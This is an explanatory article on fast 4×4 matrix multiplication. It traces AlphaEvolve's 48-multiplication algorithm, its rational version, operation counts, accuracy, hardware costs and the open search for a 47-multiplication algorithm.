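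|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 1969 | 2×2 | 7 | 2.8074 |
| Pan, 1978 | 70×70 | 143,640 | 2.7951 |
| Kaporin, 2024, and AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 4×4 | 48 | 2.7925 |
| Smirnov, 2013 | 3×3 by 3×6 | 40 | 2.7743 |
| Pan, 1982 | 44×44 | 36,133 | 2.7734 |

In theory, much lower exponents are possible. Dario Bini and colleagues reached 2.780 in 1979 by building exact algorithms out of approximate ones, so the exponent of AlphaEvolve's algorithm, 2.7925, would last have been a record in 1978. Arnold Schönhage got to 2.522 in 1981, and Don Coppersmith and Winograd to 2.376 later that decade. Progress then almost stopped, and the best upper bound on ω was 2.371339 when DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve's algorithm. In August 2026, researchers lowered it slightly with AlphaEvolve's help. Algorithms of this kind save work only on matrices far too large for any computer.

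A few weeks later, OpenAI settled the question. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a bound on ω below 2.258 over the complex numbers in late September, then proved on 2 October that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof uses the way polynomial multiplication behaves in Strassen's theory for comparing arrays such as the matrix multiplication tensor. Rafael Pass soon gave an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the bound to every field. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm on 27 October.

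On 24 November, OpenAI proved that 9/4 is also the lowest possible exponent, over every field, and formalized the result in Lean. Many researchers had expected ω to be 2, the smallest conceivable value because the result has n² entries. The proof is by contradiction. According to Maier, it supposes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and uses that algorithm to repeatedly compress a network of small components that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets a minimum size for such networks. Enough rounds of compression would shrink the network below that minimum, so the algorithm cannot exist.

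The new theorem rules out a bilinear algorithm for 4×4 matrices with 22 multiplications, but not one with 47. An algorithm with R multiplications has exponent log₄R, so the theorem only requires R to be at least 4^(9/4), or about 22.6.

### How much the result matters

In June 2025, Davis doubted that the matrix results had any practical value or much theoretical interest, though he stressed that he was not an expert. His main objection was that the algorithm uses complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so he estimated that AlphaEvolve's algorithm would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for two real matrices, depending on how many of the 48 products are complex. He thought it might help with long series of dense complex matrices at high precision, but considered such cases rare. He also pointed out that the algorithm's exponent was far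 above the 2.37 already known in theory.

The rational version resolves the objection about complex numbers. The comparison with an exponent of 2.37 is less informative than it looks, because the algorithms behind that figure are useless in practice, as Davis himself said. Pan's 1982 algorithm and Smirnov's are better comparisons because they work at realistic sizes, and their exponents are also lower than AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve's advantage is a slightly lower exponent than Strassen's on blocks as small as 4×4.

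Arguments for the result's importance are mostly about how AlphaEvolve found it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* ranks it above AlphaTensor's results in some respects, partly because the record had stood for so long and the same system works on many other problems. In Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, a researcher calls AlphaEvolve "the first successful demonstration of new discoveries based on general-purpose LLMs". Davis was also impressed by the range of problems and by the drop in language-model samples from millions to thousands.

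Kaporin's paper weakens the argument that AlphaEvolve's result is important because the record had stood for so long, since Kaporin had already broken it alone with a conventional solver. The paper does not affect the argument that AlphaEvolve is important because it works on many kinds of problem. Kaporin designed his method for the Brent equations, whereas DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve on data centres and geometry.

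AlphaEvolve's algorithm is still the first known bilinear algorithm for 4×4 matrices that uses fewer than 49 multiplications and can be rewritten without complex numbers by a change of basis. It therefore led to the first improvement on Strassen's 49 using only real, and even rational, coefficients. DeepMind did not claim this in May 2025, because other people produced the rational version a month later.

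## Does the algorithm need complex numbers, what does it cost, and could 47 suffice?

The algorithm does not need complex numbers, but the version DeepMind published contains the imaginary unit i. Applying that version once to real matrices could therefore take up to 144 real multiplications, three for each of the 48 complex products, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method.

For large matrices, the penalty never exceeds a factor of three, because three real multiplications replace each complex one only at the bottom of the recursion. The exponent therefore stays at 2.7925. But each level of recursion uses only 2% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, so making up a factor of three takes 54 levels, which requires a matrix with more than 10³² rows.

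### Removing the imaginary unit

In June 2025, Dumas and colleagues found a change of basis that makes all the coefficients rational. They used the algorithm's symmetries, which are the changes of basis that only reorder its 48 products, instead of working with all 2,304 coefficients.

They worked with a group of 32 symmetries. Applying these to one product whose matrices U, V and W have rank 1 gives 32 different products of the algorithm. Applying them to one product whose matrices have rank 2 gives the other 16, each of them twice. These two "seeds" and the symmetries therefore determine the whole algorithm. Four of the symmetries generate the rest, so a change of basis makes all 48 products rational if it does so for the two seeds and the four generating symmetries. Dumas and colleagues found one whose entries are all 0, ±1 or ±i. This is one of the resulting products:

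```
m₃ = ½ (−a₁₃ + a₂₃ + a₃₃ + a₄₃)(b₁₂ + b₃₂)
```

The algorithm adds m₃ to c₂₂ and c₄₂ and subtracts it from c₂₃ and c₄₃. Many of the other products are longer, and in some of them the second factor combines all 16 entries of B.

The only fractions in the algorithm are halves, quarters and eighths, so it works in any number system in which 2 has an inverse. Modulo 7, for example, the inverse of 2 is 4, because 2 × 4 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1. The algorithm fails in characteristic 2. It also fails in 64-bit integer arithmetic, which works modulo 2⁶⁴, unless the program leaves out the fractions and divides the final result by 8, which loses three bits.

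The same approach gave a rational version of AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication algorithm for 3×4 by 4×7 matrices. Applying the rational 4×4 algorithm twice handles the 4×4 by 4×8 case, so none of AlphaEvolve's 14 improvements still requires complex numbers.

### A general test

Dumas and colleagues relied on the symmetries of this particular algorithm. In February 2026, Moran and colleagues published a test for complex algorithms in general. For each product, they multiply its three coefficient matrices to get M = U V Wᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. A change of basis turns M into XMX⁻¹ for some invertible matrix X, because the other two matrices cancel. If the new coefficients are all rational, XMX⁻¹ stays the same when −i replaces i everywhere. Writing conj for this replacement,

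```
X M X⁻¹  =  conj(X) conj(M) conj(X)⁻¹

so   S M = conj(M) S     with  S = conj(X)⁻¹ X
```

A single matrix S has to satisfy S M = conj(M) S for all 48 products. These equations are linear in the entries of S, so a computer can easily solve them. S · conj(S) must also be the identity matrix. If no S meets both conditions, no change of basis can remove i. Moran and colleagues used this test to prove that Kaporin's algorithm has no real equivalent.

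For AlphaEvolve's algorithm, S exists and is unique up to a constant factor. To construct X from it, one looks for rows x that satisfy conj(x) · S = x:

```
      0  0  0  1            1  0  0  1
S  =  0  0  i  0      X  =  0  1  i  0
      0  i  0  0            0  i  1  0
      1  0  0  0            i  0  0 −i
```

For example, the second row of X is (0, 1, i, 0). Its conjugate is (0, 1, −i, 0), and multiplying that by S gives (0, 1, i, 0) again. Repeating the calculation with V Wᵀ U and Wᵀ U V gives the other two matrices of the change of basis. One is diagonal with entries i, i, i and 1, and the other is the identity.

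Moran and colleagues also showed that no equivalent algorithm has only whole-number coefficients. Their proof uses the trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is the same for M and XMX⁻¹. If the coefficients were whole numbers, every M and every product of two Ms would have whole-number entries, and therefore a whole-number trace. In AlphaEvolve's algorithm, each M has trace 1 or 2, but two of them have a product with trace ½.

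So a search modulo 2 could not have led to this algorithm, because Hensel lifting produces fractions with odd denominators, such as ⅓, and adding or multiplying these never gives ½. A different 48-multiplication algorithm might still have whole-number coefficients, because the proof covers only algorithms equivalent to AlphaEvolve's.

### The cost of the additions

The rational algorithm, written out term by term, takes 1,216 additions and multiplications by constants on top of its 48 products. Many of the sums overlap, so a program can compute the shared parts once and reuse them. Dumas and colleagues cut the 1,216 operations to 315 this way.

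By October 2026, the operation count had fallen to 204, made up of 200 additions or subtractions and four halvings. In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4×4×4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) searched among the equivalent algorithms for one in which as many of the matrices U, V and W as possible have a single nonzero entry. If U has only one, for instance, the first factor is an entry of A and takes no additions. In their best version, 30 of the 144 matrices have a single nonzero entry. Another version had fewer nonzero coefficients overall, 624 instead of 760, but needed 230 operations. Finding the shortest program is NP-hard, so in practice the search relies on heuristics, and 204 may not be the minimum.

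The main competitor is Winograd's variant of Strassen's method, which is unrelated to Winograd's 1968 method. It uses 15 additions for 2×2 matrices, compared with 18 in Strassen's original. Applied at two levels of recursion, it uses 165 additions for 4×4 matrices, and further optimization has reduced that to 156.

These counts allow a rough calculation of when the new algorithm uses fewer operations than two levels of Winograd's variant, though Dumas and colleagues do not make it. For a 4×4 grid of m×m blocks, the new algorithm saves one block product but needs 204 − 156 = 48 more block additions. The product takes 2m³ − m² operations by the schoolbook method, and the additions take 48m². These are equal at m = 24.5, so the algorithm saves operations once the blocks are about 25×25 and the whole matrix about 100×100. With the earlier counts of 315 and 165 additions, the break-even point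 was about 75×75 blocks. For 1,000×1,000 matrices, one step of the new algorithm takes 1.51 billion operations, 1.8% fewer than two levels of Winograd's variant.

The comparison changes if both methods continue down to single entries, because then the extra additions also occur on tiny blocks, where they outweigh the saved product. The total number of operations is then approximately a constant times n^2.7925 for the new algorithm and a constant times n^2.8074 for Strassen's. Dumas and colleagues give these constants:

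| Algorithm | Products | Other operations | Constant | Constant in an alternative basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd's variant of Strassen, two levels | 49 | 156 | 5.73 | 5 |
| Rational algorithm, 2025 | 48 | 315 | 10.84 | 7 |
| Rational algorithm, October 2026 | 48 | 204 | 7.38 | 5.67 |

The new algorithm has a constant of 7.38, compared with 5.73 for the other algorithm, so it needs fewer operations only from the 13th level of recursion, when the matrices have about 67 million rows. It therefore makes sense to use it on large blocks and switch to another method for small ones.

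The figures in the last column come from a technique that moves some additions out of the recursion. The program converts both matrices to another basis at the start, does the recursive steps there with fewer additions, and converts the result back at the end. On large matrices, the conversions take a negligible share of the operations. But the version with a constant of 5.67 turns every 16 blocks of A or B into 24, so the data grow by half at each level. On a single pair of 4×4 matrices, a closely related version takes 321 operations, compared with 252 for the ordinary program.

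### Rounding errors

Computers round the result of nearly every operation on decimal numbers. Fast algorithms tend to be less accurate than the schoolbook method because they create large intermediate values that later cancel, while the rounding errors remain.

An invertible change of basis can reduce these errors. In a paper first posted in March 2026 and revised in July, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, searched the algorithms equivalent to the rational one for a more accurate version. For each algorithm, they computed an upper bound on the largest error in the result, which grows as a power of n. The power depends on whether one measures the input matrices by the square root of the sum of their squared entries or by their largest entry:

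| Algorithm | Power of n, sum of squares | Power of n, largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.772 | 3.585 |
| More accurate 2×2 algorithm, 2024 | 2.577 | 4.128 |
| Rational 4×4 algorithm, 2025 | 2.628 | 4.085 |
| More accurate 4×4 algorithm, 2026 | 2.335 | 3.605 |

The new version has the best error bound by the first measure, but Strassen's method is slightly better by the second. These are upper bounds, so actual errors can be much smaller. In tests on random matrices with normally distributed entries, the new version was almost always the most accurate of the fast algorithms. However, it needs more computation. The best known constant for such a version is 9.19, according to the University of Lille's catalogue, compared with 7.38 for the version that needs the least.

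### Speed in practice

No published timing seems to show the 48-multiplication algorithm beating Strassen's method on a real processor. Dumas and colleagues do not claim a measured speedup in their October paper and leave timing experiments to future work.

Operation counts leave out the time spent moving data. Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 blocks uses each number 1,000 times, so a processor can do a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches into fast memory. Adding two blocks uses each number only once, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. The algorithm's 204 block operations therefore take a larger share of the running time than of the arithmetic, and their intermediate results need extra memory. Chip makers have also spent decades tuning their routines for ordinary matrix multiplication. These factors can easily cancel out a 1.8% reduction in operations.

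For a single pair of 4×4 matrices of plain numbers, the algorithm is worse on a processor. It takes 252 operations, while the schoolbook method takes 112 (64 multiplications and 48 additions).

The algorithm is better suited to a special-purpose circuit, because a multiplier takes up much more chip area than an adder, and the difference grows with the number of bits. Napoli (2026), in *AlphaEvolve-Based Rank-48 Algorithm for 4×4 Real-Valued Matrix Multiplication*, designed such a circuit for the rational version, using a 28-nanometre process. It needs less hardware than a schoolbook circuit when the input numbers have more than about 40 bits, but the schoolbook circuit is still faster and uses less power. Chips for AI mostly work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, far below the 40-bit threshold.

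### The search for 47

The fewest multiplications known for a bilinear 4×4 algorithm depend on the number system:

| Number system | Multiplications | First found by |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic 2, such as single bits | 47 | AlphaTensor, 2022 |
| Complex numbers | 48 | Kaporin, 2024 |
| Rational and real numbers | 48 | Dumas and colleagues, 2025 |

In November 2026, the University of Lille's catalogue still listed 48 as the best known count outside characteristic 2. Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems includes finding a complex algorithm with 47 multiplications, which was still open in August. Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, but warns that someone might find 47 by using more computing power, without any new mathematical insight.

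Epoch AI accepts only exact solutions, which rules out approximations such as Smirnov's with 46 products. The coefficients may be fractions or roots of polynomials, such as √2, but they may not be written as decimals, even 0.5.

A proof that 47 is impossible also seems far off. OpenAI's proof that ω cannot be lower than 9/4 implies only that at least 23 multiplications are necessary, and a stronger bound that Markus Bläser proved in 2003 gives only 34. Many techniques for proving lower bounds apply equally to algorithms that only approximate the product. Smirnov's approximations need only 46 multiplications, so these techniques can never rule out 47. A proof would have to use some property that exact algorithms have and approximate ones lack.
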